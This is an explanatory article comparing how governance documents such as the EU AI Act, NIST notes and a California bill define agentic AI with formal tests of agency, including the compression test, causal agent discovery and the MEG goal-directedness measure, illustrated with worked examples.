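# How governance documents define agentic AI, compared with formal criteria for agency

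## What is an AI agent, and what does a definition do in a governance document?

In ordinary policy use, an AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools such as a web search, a payment service or a command line. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Companies use them to write and test software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications. Governance documents often call such systems "agentic AI", though some use that term only for several agents working together.

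Regulators, standards bodies and developers define "AI agent" and "agentic AI" to specify which products a rule or piece of guidance covers, but they have not yet settled on one wording. In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists studied agency long before language models existed, and some of that research produced mathematical tests for it. These tests assess whether a system's behaviour is directed at an outcome, which is separate from whether the system uses tools or runs without supervision.

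### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. It takes in a prompt, produces a continuation, and keeps no record of the exchange. An agent adds ordinary software, the scaffold, which runs the model again and again and carries out some of what it outputs. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a note from the US standards agency, describes this as the leading design for agents today. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

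1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and the inputs for it.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message and no further tool call.

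In Bolin's example, a user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first tool call contains a shell command that prints the file. The model can't open the file itself, so the scaffold runs the command on the user's machine and returns the contents as text in the next prompt. One request can lead to hundreds of such calls. Often the main product is the changed code on the machine, and the closing message only signals that the turn is over.

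The loop takes very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small research agent, Ark, whose complete loop fills 18 lines of Python in a 1,471-line program. On each pass, the scaffold (the code around the model) prompts the model for its next action, which can be to list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests or finish. "Finish" returns the proposed changes and ends the run. The scaffold executes any other action and stores the result in a list, and it ends the run if the number of passes reaches a cap. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the scaffold must resend the relevant history each time, so any continuity between steps comes from the scaffold's records. The agent's competence comes mostly from the model. Ark solved 8 of 10 software maintenance tasks with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, while two smaller open-weight models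 that Valente tried during development performed poorly.

Sources use the word "scaffold" differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, calls the part that runs the loop the "harness" and the part that supplies tools and memory the "scaffold". *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses both words for everything in the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the distinction matters most to people who need to reason about the parts separately, for instance when training models. The broad sense of "scaffold" is adequate for governance.

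The loop varies between products in two ways that matter for definitions. The first is what selects the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, separates workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Actual products use both designs, and some combine them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents. In nine of them, the model selects the tools. In two, the scaffold fixes the sequence and calls the model at set points. In another, the user drives the outer loop and the model has no tools to call. The thirteenth, Prometheus, is a hybrid in which the model selects tools within each stage and code controls the move from one stage to the next.

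The other variable is whether the scaffold pauses before an action so that a person can approve it. Reid and colleagues treat these checkpoints as what governs an agent's autonomy, by which they mean how far it can decide on and carry out actions independently.

### Operational definitions and formal criteria

An operational definition is one that a company or authority can use to decide whether a document covers a system. The U.S. federal law on electronic signatures has contained one since 2000. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual at the time". The definition does not require goals, planning or learning. Applying it means checking whether a person reviewed or acted on the transaction when it happened.

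A formal criterion is a mathematically stated condition or measure that decides whether, or how far, a system is an agent. It usually starts from the system's policy, meaning the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of research agents, writes the policy of a language-model agent in a form that simplifies to

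$$\pi(a \mid s) = f\big(\pi_M(a \mid s),\ \pi_S(a \mid s)\big)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the situation in which it is taken, and each $\pi$ is a policy, which gives the probability of an action in a situation. The model's policy is $\pi_M$, the scaffold's is $\pi_S$ (how it prompts, routes tool calls and manages memory), and the function $f$ combines them into what the agent does. The formula only describes the agent's behavior, while a formal criterion adds a condition that the policy must meet, for example that it would have been different if the actions had had different effects.

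Three questions apply to definitions of either kind:

- What is the unit: the model, the system, or the system plus the process that made it?
- Which property counts?
- How would anyone check?

Whether a definition covers the model or the whole system can decide if something counts as an agent, before any of its properties are considered. Osmond and Jego point out that a very advanced model has no agency if people use it only to generate text, while a smaller and older model in a loop with write access to a database is highly agentic. A definition that covers only the model will miss this difference. A definition that covers the whole system must still specify which parts belong to the agent. The study of research agents treats tools as part of the agent's environment, but it counts the code that passes tool calls along as part of the scaffold, and so as part of the agent. On that reading,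 the command line belongs to the environment the agent acts on.

Training matters when judging whether a system's behaviour depends on its effects, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task but were set during training in response to results. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent gain in agents' abilities to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that strengthens outputs that pass an automatic check. If other outputs had passed, training would have produced a different model. The judgement may therefore change depending on whether the system is assessed alone or together with its training.

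The sources disagree about the defining property of an agent more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without a loop as an AI agent for their purposes. They note that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation all have loops too, so they narrow their subject further to systems that contain a language model. Osmond and Jego likewise hold that autonomy is structural, the shift from a single model output to a repeating cycle, and they criticise regulators for treating it as a level. That seems only half right. Whether a system has a loop is a yes-or-no fact, but how much happens inside the loop without a person's involvement is a matter of degree, and Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention".

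They also object to regulators' use of words such as "reason" and "plan", which they think attribute deliberation to statistical prediction. Reid and colleagues have a workable reply, which is that when they write that an agent plans, they mean it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They make no assumption about what goes on inside the agent.

Operational definitions ought to be easier to check than other kinds. In *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyses a bill to define agentic AI in state law. The committee argues that companies must be able to tell whether a statute covers them, because their duties and liability can depend on it, and that businesses and courts should not have to work through highly technical questions of design. Its staff therefore favour definitions built on "what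 a system does, rather than how it does it". The bill's text at that point covered only "stochastic" AI, roughly AI whose outputs involve chance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that enforcement agencies would have to establish how stochastic a system is before any obligation applied.

The loop is part of how a system works, and it is easy to find for anyone who has the source code. But Valente notes that the makers of Claude Code and Cursor, two leading commercial coding agents, do not disclose their implementations. Observing a system from outside does not always reveal the loop either. A customer who receives a refund, for example, cannot tell whether a model or a fixed rule chose the steps that led to it. A formal criterion may also depend on what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Logs of normal operation are not enough to determine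 this, so someone has to run an experiment or build a model of the environment.

### What a definition does in a document

Definitions in governance documents serve several purposes, and wording that suits one may work poorly for another. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains examples of most of these purposes, although it has no legal definition of "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

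The Act's definition of an "AI system" sets the scope of most of the law. Software outside that definition is not subject to the Act's rules for AI systems.

Within that scope, definitions of narrower categories trigger particular duties. For example, a system that screens job applications falls under a use the Act lists as high-risk, and the Act has a chapter of requirements for such uses.

**Setting a threshold.** The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one able to do a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Its developer then has additional obligations. A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a phrase like "limited supervision", but this one measures the model's training rather than what systems built on the model can do.

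Definitions in a governance document help allocate responsibility. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. When one company builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, Nannini and colleagues explain, the law regulates the model and the system separately. The model's provider has duties for the model, while the system's provider and the deployer each have their own duties for the system.

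Some definitions are only meant to describe how a term is used, so that discussion is clearer. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the intergovernmental organisation's AI policy site, summarises how the literature uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI". It carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the OECD's.

A definition by itself imposes no duty on anyone, even in a binding law. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the EU institutions' manual for drafting legislation, makes this a rule: definitions must not contain "autonomous normative provisions". One of its examples of poor drafting is a definition of "complaint" that also bans revealing the complainant's identity to a ship's master or owner. The ban belongs with the act's other obligations, where readers will look for it. Definitions still have legal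 effect, because they determine whom those obligations reach. For example, the guide cites a directive that defines "vehicle" to exclude anything with a top speed of 25 km/h or less, so the directive's obligations don't apply to the makers of those vehicles.

Whether a definition matters legally depends on the document it appears in and the duties that use the term. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has a careful scope clause, which covers agent systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system itself and excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. But the document is a call for comments, and nobody had to respond. The California bill would create duties, mainly for the state. Its Office of Emergency Services would have to consider agentic AI when making recommendations about threats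 to critical infrastructure. The bill would give developers a label but would not, by itself, impose new obligations on them.

Descriptive wording can later become law. California's legislature adapted its 2024 statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" mainly from the OECD's. Eighteen months after it took effect, that definition appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. For agentic AI, the committee's analysis sketches possible statutory language based on the OECD's descriptive work. Its staff want a broad definition from the start because a legislature can more easily narrow a broad term for one statute than widen a narrow one that other laws already use.

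### Five test systems

The following five systems are simple enough to describe completely, and between them they vary the features on which most definitions rely.

1. **A thermostat.** A sensor reads the room temperature, and a switch turns the heating on below a set point and off above it. The device contains no learned model. Its owner chooses the set point and does nothing else.

2. **A chat assistant without tools.** A language model answers each message with a single response. The surrounding software resends the conversation at every turn but gives the model no tools, so its outputs affect the world only through the people who read them.

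3. **A refund workflow.** A customer's email arrives, and a model labels it a refund request, a general question or a technical problem. Fixed code chooses every step after that. For a refund request it looks up the order, compares the price and date with preset limits, and either pays or sends a refusal. No employee sees the case first. Anthropic gives this kind of sorting of customer queries as an example of a workflow.

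4. **A coding agent without approvals.** One model runs in a loop with access to a shell on a developer's machine. It has the developer's own permissions, including use of the network. The developer types a task, such as repairing a failing test, and comes back when the agent has finished. In between, the model's outputs determine which commands run, in what order, and when the work stops.

5. **The same coding agent with approvals.** The model, tools and task are those of system 4. Before each command runs, the scaffold shows it to the developer, who allows or refuses it. A refusal goes back to the model as the result of that step.

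The two coding agents differ only in supervision, so a definition that classifies them differently must depend on supervision, whatever else its wording mentions. The chat assistant could run on the same model as either coding agent, in which case a definition that classifies models could not distinguish them. The refund workflow is autonomous in one common sense, because it moves money with nobody watching, but not in another, because the model inside it never selects a step. The thermostat has a feedback loop but no AI, so the words "AI system" at the start of a definition may be all that excludes it.

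## Which formal tests decide whether a system is an agent?

Two of the most fully worked-out formal tests of agency start from the intentional stance, which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed from 1971 onwards. An observer who takes this stance towards something treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett compared this with the physical stance, which bases predictions on a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which bases them on what its makers built it to do. An observer can take any of the three towards anything, and the reason to choose one is that it predicts well for the effort involved.

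*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's cases. A falling stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain that path better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't account for its shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. For a computer that plays games, the paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

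Dennett's account is informal, and people who accept it can still disagree about whether a simple system is an agent. Some AI textbooks count thermostats as agents, while some philosophers reply that thermostats only behave as if they were agents in some ways. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, see a similar dispute in current arguments about language models.

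### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn "helps to predict it" into a probability. They consider a system that receives an input $x$ and returns an output $y$ at each step. Described as a device, the system is a rule that goes straight from the history of inputs and outputs to a probability for the next output. Described as an agent, it is a utility function, which scores outcomes, together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the actions that score best. The calculation runs as follows:

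1. Give every candidate device rule a prior weight, and average the probabilities that the rules assign to the outputs the system actually produced. Call the result $M_d$.
2. For every candidate goal, use a model of the environment to find the best actions at each step. Assume that the system takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. Average over the values of $\epsilon$ and over the goals, again with prior weights, to get $M_g$.
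3. Start with even odds between "device" and "agent" and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

In the most general version, a description that takes $\ell$ bits to write has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter descriptions start with an advantage. This is why people call the method a compression test. Under this test, a system is an agent to the extent that naming its goal is a shorter way to reproduce its behaviour than listing its reactions.

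The prior must be chosen carefully because a general programming language can also express "plan for this goal" as a device program, so a device description never has to be longer than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalizes computing time. But this prior does not count the time the agent description spends on planning, which may make everything look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. Their subtitle calls the definition "relative", and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

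They tested the method in a grid world, a small simulated maze containing four coloured balloons. A triangle moves one cell at a time along paths the experimenters chose. Each candidate goal was to reach one of the four balloons. The candidate devices could react only to the type of cell in front and to their own last move, but even with this limit there are more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path, so lower is better.

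| Path of the triangle | As device | As agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
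| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon has a gap of 6.85, which means odds of roughly 940 to 1 for "agent". The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as agency because the balloon is hard to reach and few reactive rules would get there. A simple turning rule fits the wall-follower better than a goal of avoiding walls.

Two of the rows are somewhat questionable. The triangle that changes its target is classified as an agent only because the experimenters allowed its goal to change. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.14, well behind the device description. Neither description fits the random walk, but the method has only these two options, so it classifies the walk as a device, the less bad fit, with 92% probability.

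The experimenters also supplied the map and the list of possible goals, and the test depends on both. McGregor and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely optimal way to reach some goal in some environment. Their proof uses a trivial goal that becomes impossible to reach if the system departs at all from its actual behaviour. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour, and they cite the agents-and-devices test as an attempt of that kind. Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the system is an agent. The agents-and-devices test can discount the trivial goal because it takes as long to write down as the behaviour itself and so compresses nothing. But the result then depends mostly on the prior over goals, and a tester who used a different list could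 get a different answer. McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a better solution. Their own framework can't rank one attribution of goals above another, and they suspect that the remedy lies in the limits on an agent's memory and reasoning.

Another approach is to examine the system's internal workings. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows the system's internal dynamics. They ask whether its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, and whether its outputs are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. As a practical test, this would be demanding because it requires full access to the internals and excludes any system that only approximates Bayesian updating.

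### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) read Dennett differently in *Discovering Agents*. In their view, what matters about agents is that reasons move their outputs, meaning that an agent acts as it does because of what the action will bring about. Such a system would act differently if it knew that the world worked differently, so they define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

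Causal graphs make this precise. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, and anything that changes as a result must be downstream of that variable.

Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$), ends up in one of the outer squares ($X$), and gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if the cheese is there and 0 otherwise. The graph is $D \to X \to U$. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The chances of getting the cheese are then

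$$\text{right: } pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

$$\text{left: } p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$$

so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. Making the ice so treacherous that $p$ falls to 0.25, with the cheese back on the right, has the same effect: the mouse does best by aiming left and slipping. The advantage of going right works out at $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which changes sign only when $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. So an experimenter who lowered $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change in an ideal mouse and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't adapt.

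The ordinary graph has no variables for $p$, $q$ or the mouse's decision rule, because these are facts about how each variable depends on the ones before it, not events in a trial. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of them, written $\tilde{X}$, $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{D}$. An agent appears as an arrow between mechanisms. Here the arrow runs from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, because changing the distribution of the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule.

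The difference between a variable and its mechanism is easiest to see over many trials. If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on its habits, they intervene on the variable $U$, and the mouse can't adjust. If they put the cheese mostly on the left from now on, they intervene on the mechanism $\tilde{U}$, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials and change its rule. The definition concerns changes to the mechanism that the system has had a chance to learn about.

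Two algorithms turn experiments into a verdict. The first draws the arrows. For each pair of variables, mechanisms included, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one and watches whether the other responds. It then checks each arrow between mechanisms to separate ends from means:

- Does the response survive when the variable that changed no longer affects anything further on? The mouse's response to the cheese does, since nothing lies beyond $U$. Its response to the ice doesn't. If its position has no bearing on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the floor is.
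- Does the response disappear when the system's own choice no longer affects anything? It should, because a mouse whose choices make no difference has no reason to revise them.

An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. The second algorithm labels a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Here $D$ is the decision, $U$ is the utility, and the mouse's position $X$ matters only as a means to $U$. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

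Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct picture under five assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision that can influence its utility, and separate agents aren't tied together through a shared one.
2. Agents choose optimally in every situation, including every situation that the experimenter creates.
3. Agents break ties in a consistent way, so they never switch between equally good rules for no reason.
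4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the terminal sense.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

These conditions are strong. No real animal or program satisfies the second exactly, and the fifth is realistic mainly in simulations. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find decisions if the experimenter's changes are large enough to alter the best policy and the system can respond to them, but it may also produce false positives. The theorem shows that if a system consists of ideal players, the algorithms will find them, but it gives no guarantee for a system that fits this description only loosely.

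The algorithm misidentifies agents when the first assumption fails. It merges a human and a robot assistant into a single agent if they share one utility, and it fails to detect an agent that can affect its own utility only through another agent's reaction. The classification also depends on which variables the modeller includes.

### The rock, the thermostat and the trained policy

Kenton and colleagues don't count a rock as an agent even if it happens to be the optimal size for blocking a pipe, because it wouldn't have been a different size if the pipe had been wider.

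The thermostat is a harder case because it reacts to its surroundings. Its output changes with the temperature, but the definition is about its rule for turning temperature into output, and that rule stays the same. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, make the room colder, and leave it on. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

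Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Most such systems would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. The training process counts as an agent, but the learned policy generally doesn't, because it doesn't change after training.

*Discovering Agents* admits that considering a system's creation process may seem inconvenient, but regards it as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. There's something to this, but if the designers are included, most things made for a purpose will pass the test. The paper notes that a thermometer would have been made slightly differently if people measured temperature on another scale, so even a thermometer can pass. A reader commenting on the forum post that announced the paper objected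 that people usually think of agents as physical systems, and that a system plus its history is a strange candidate. The same reader pointed out that agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event, so the assumption that a policy stays fixed during an interaction doesn't hold for them.

### Do the objections to the compression test succeed?

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the agents-and-devices test. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, any description of it is already short, so there is nothing to compress. And because the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, it may wrongly classify something accidentally optimal, such as the rock, as an agent.

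The objection about small choices is right. This follows from applying Orseau and colleagues' grid-world formulas to the mouse, a case they don't work through themselves. If the mouse gets the same input at the start of every trial and goes right $n$ times in a row, the device description gives this record a probability of $1/(n+1)$. The agent description, with cheese as the goal, gives it the same probability, so the odds between the two descriptions stay even however many trials are run.

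But the problem is more with the data than with the method. Suppose the mouse goes right for ten trials and then, once it knows that the cheese has moved, left for ten. A device rule of the grid-world kind now has to cover two opposite responses to the same input, so the probability it assigns to the twenty choices drops to $1/(21 \times 184{,}756)$. The agent description, if the tester's model of the environment includes the move, predicts all twenty choices and assigns them $1/21$. The odds are therefore about 185,000 to 1 for "agent". So the Bayesian comparison can detect adaptation when the data include behaviour from before and after an intervention.

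The rock is a poor example for the other objection, because a test based on brevity gives no reason to describe the rock as having a goal. "Stays where it is" covers everything the rock does and is at least as short as "wants to reduce the flow of water", which also needs a model of the pipe.

Formal tests can disagree about systems with complicated behaviour, such as AlphaGo's policy network. For Orseau and colleagues, the network strongly invites the intentional stance, which means predicting its behaviour by assuming it has goals. For Kenton and colleagues, it is a frozen policy rather than an agent. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would presumably keep playing for more. Whether to call it an agent depends on what the label is for. Assuming that the network is trying to win helps predict its next move under the usual rules, but would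 mislead someone who wants to know what it will do when circumstances change.

### What "frozen" means for a language model

Kenton and colleagues wrote about policies that stop changing when training stops. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own skills, most language-model agents also run with fixed weights because constant updates would be costly and complex. Any adaptation then has to come through the input, so an agent's behaviour can still change while its weights stay fixed.

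*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through memory with learning through weight updates. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, and was scored on each task before it could learn anything from that task. With no memory of earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. With the same frozen weights but records of its earlier attempts in the context (the text the model receives), it succeeded 49.4% of the time. Adding weight updates through reinforcement learning raised this only to 51.6%. The model with a memory looked up less about its environment and finished faster, but it often skipped checks that the current task needed. The study didn't change what the model's actions did, so it didn't run the causal test, but it does show that a system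 can learn a good deal without changing its weights.

In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) study how far such learning can go in models with fixed weights whose actions determine what they see next. At each step, the model chooses an action based on the transcript so far, and the environment's response is then added to the transcript. Wu and colleagues prove that for each algorithm in a broad class of learning algorithms, over a limited number of steps, some transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with fixed weights can imitate the algorithm to any desired accuracy. The class includes algorithms for bandit problems, in which a player learns by trial and error which of several options pays best. In experiments, transformers also learned to carry out three algorithms of this general kind.

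Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm as an example in an appendix. Its choice in the second round depends on the reward in the first, and their procedure labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility. Yet the algorithm's code is as fixed as the weights of a deployed model. Neither paper says so, but together they suggest that frozen weights alone can't disqualify a language model as an agent.

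Whether a language model with fixed weights can change its policy depends on what "policy" means. Orseau and colleagues define a policy as the complete rule from every possible history to the next action. Under that definition, the model's policy never changes, but neither does that of a mouse whose way of learning is inborn, so the causal definition of an agent would exclude its own main example. The causal definition makes more sense if a policy is the rule the system follows in the current trial, given what it has learned so far. This reading is an inference from the mouse and bandit examples, and it implies that a language model can change its policy as its context fills.

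Some of the same researchers have since moved in this direction. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree and speed. It places language models on the highest of four levels that Dennett distinguished, partly because the models "can be taught some things in the prompt". The original paper also gives a reason to count learning from a prompt as adaptation. It classifies humans as agents because they adapt when suitably informed, and it mentions plain language as an easy way to inform them, which is also how a prompt informs a model.

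*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen model reasoning over a temporary context isn't continually learning, because nothing lasting changes in the system, although an external memory can carry lessons from one trial to the next. This claim is about learning rather than agency, but it implies that an adaptation may vanish when the session ends. Information in the context also doesn't always affect behaviour. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports tests in which open-weight models struggled to use newly supplied meanings even when their internal states encoded them, and leading reasoning models had limited success.

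Whether a given model adapts therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the check on means and ends described earlier would help. Suppose an experimenter tells a model in the prompt that a command now has the opposite effect, and the model stops using it. The model could be adapting for the sake of the outcome, or simply reacting to a warning in the text. To separate the two, the experimenter could repeat the test in a setting where none of the model's commands has any effect and the model has been told so. If the message about the reversed command still changes the model's choice, the response doesn't depend on consequences, and under Kenton and colleagues' definition it is no evidence of agency.

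## How can goal-directedness be measured by degree?

The causal test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can't rank two systems that both pass. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a graded alternative called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Like the compression test, MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

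### How the score works

Knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict it, because systems with the same goal can differ in competence. An ideal mouse always goes to the cheese, while a real one sometimes goes the wrong way. MEG therefore tries every level of competence and keeps the one that fits best:

1. Choose which variables count as the system's decisions, and write the candidate goal as a utility function.
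2. For every average utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Such a policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the system's actual choices, and keep the best predictor.
4. Subtract the accuracy of blind guessing, which gives every option the same probability.

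As a formula:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*} \in \Pi_U} \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy and $U$ is the utility function. $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from step 2, and $\pi^{*}$ is any one of them. Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options available. The logarithm measures accuracy. It is 0 if $\pi^{*}$ gave the actual choice a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows $\pi$.

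For a single decision, the policies in step 2 have a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

Here $d$ is the option, $s$ is the situation, the sum runs over all options $d'$, and $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta = 0$, the policy chooses at random. As $\beta$ rises, it picks the best option more often, and when $\beta$ is negative, it favours the worst option.

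In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, each equally often, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The predicted chance of a move towards the cheese is then $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$. With natural logarithms, this equals 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$, because the fraction becomes $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$. The accuracy of that prediction is

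$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.18 - 0.32 = -0.50$$

Blind guessing between two options has an accuracy of $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor is certain and correct every time, so its accuracy is 0 and the mouse's MEG is 0.69.

The same calculation gives scores for other mice:

| Chance of going to the cheese | Accuracy of the best prediction | MEG |
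|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The MEG score isn't proportional to success. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time gets only 28% of the maximum. Predictable behaviour doesn't guarantee a positive score either. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese only half the time, and its MEG for the goal of getting cheese is 0.

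### Proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same if someone adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero. Utility has no natural unit, so a measure should not depend on whether the cheese counts as 1 point or 2. A simpler method that fixed $\beta$ at 1 would fail this requirement. The method's accuracy for a mouse that always reaches the cheese would be −0.13 with payoffs of ±1 and −0.018 with payoffs of ±2, so doubling the payoffs would make the mouse look more goal-directed. MEG avoids this by fitting $\beta$ separately for each utility function.

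The score ranges from 0 to the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all the decisions. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and a system that follows the one policy that is best for the goal reaches the maximum.

A system has a MEG of 0 for any goal that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then does equally well at the goal, so assuming that the system pursues it predicts the system's decisions no better than random guessing. For example, a program that always forecasts rain correctly has a MEG of 0 for the goal of making it rain.

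Another theorem concerns distant goals. If a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one, provided the tester considers every possible utility function over each. A system that steers towards a particular outcome next week will therefore also appear to steer towards something tomorrow, so a tester doesn't have to follow its effects indefinitely.

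### What a high or low score means

The bottom rows of the table show that a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same MEG score, for the goal of getting cheese, as one that always finds it. This follows from the result about rescaling, since multiplying a utility function by −1 turns the goal into its opposite. A refund workflow that paid exactly the customers who weren't entitled to a refund would likewise score the same as one that never made a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They also propose making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. A rule aimed at systems that pursue a particular harm would need this signed version.

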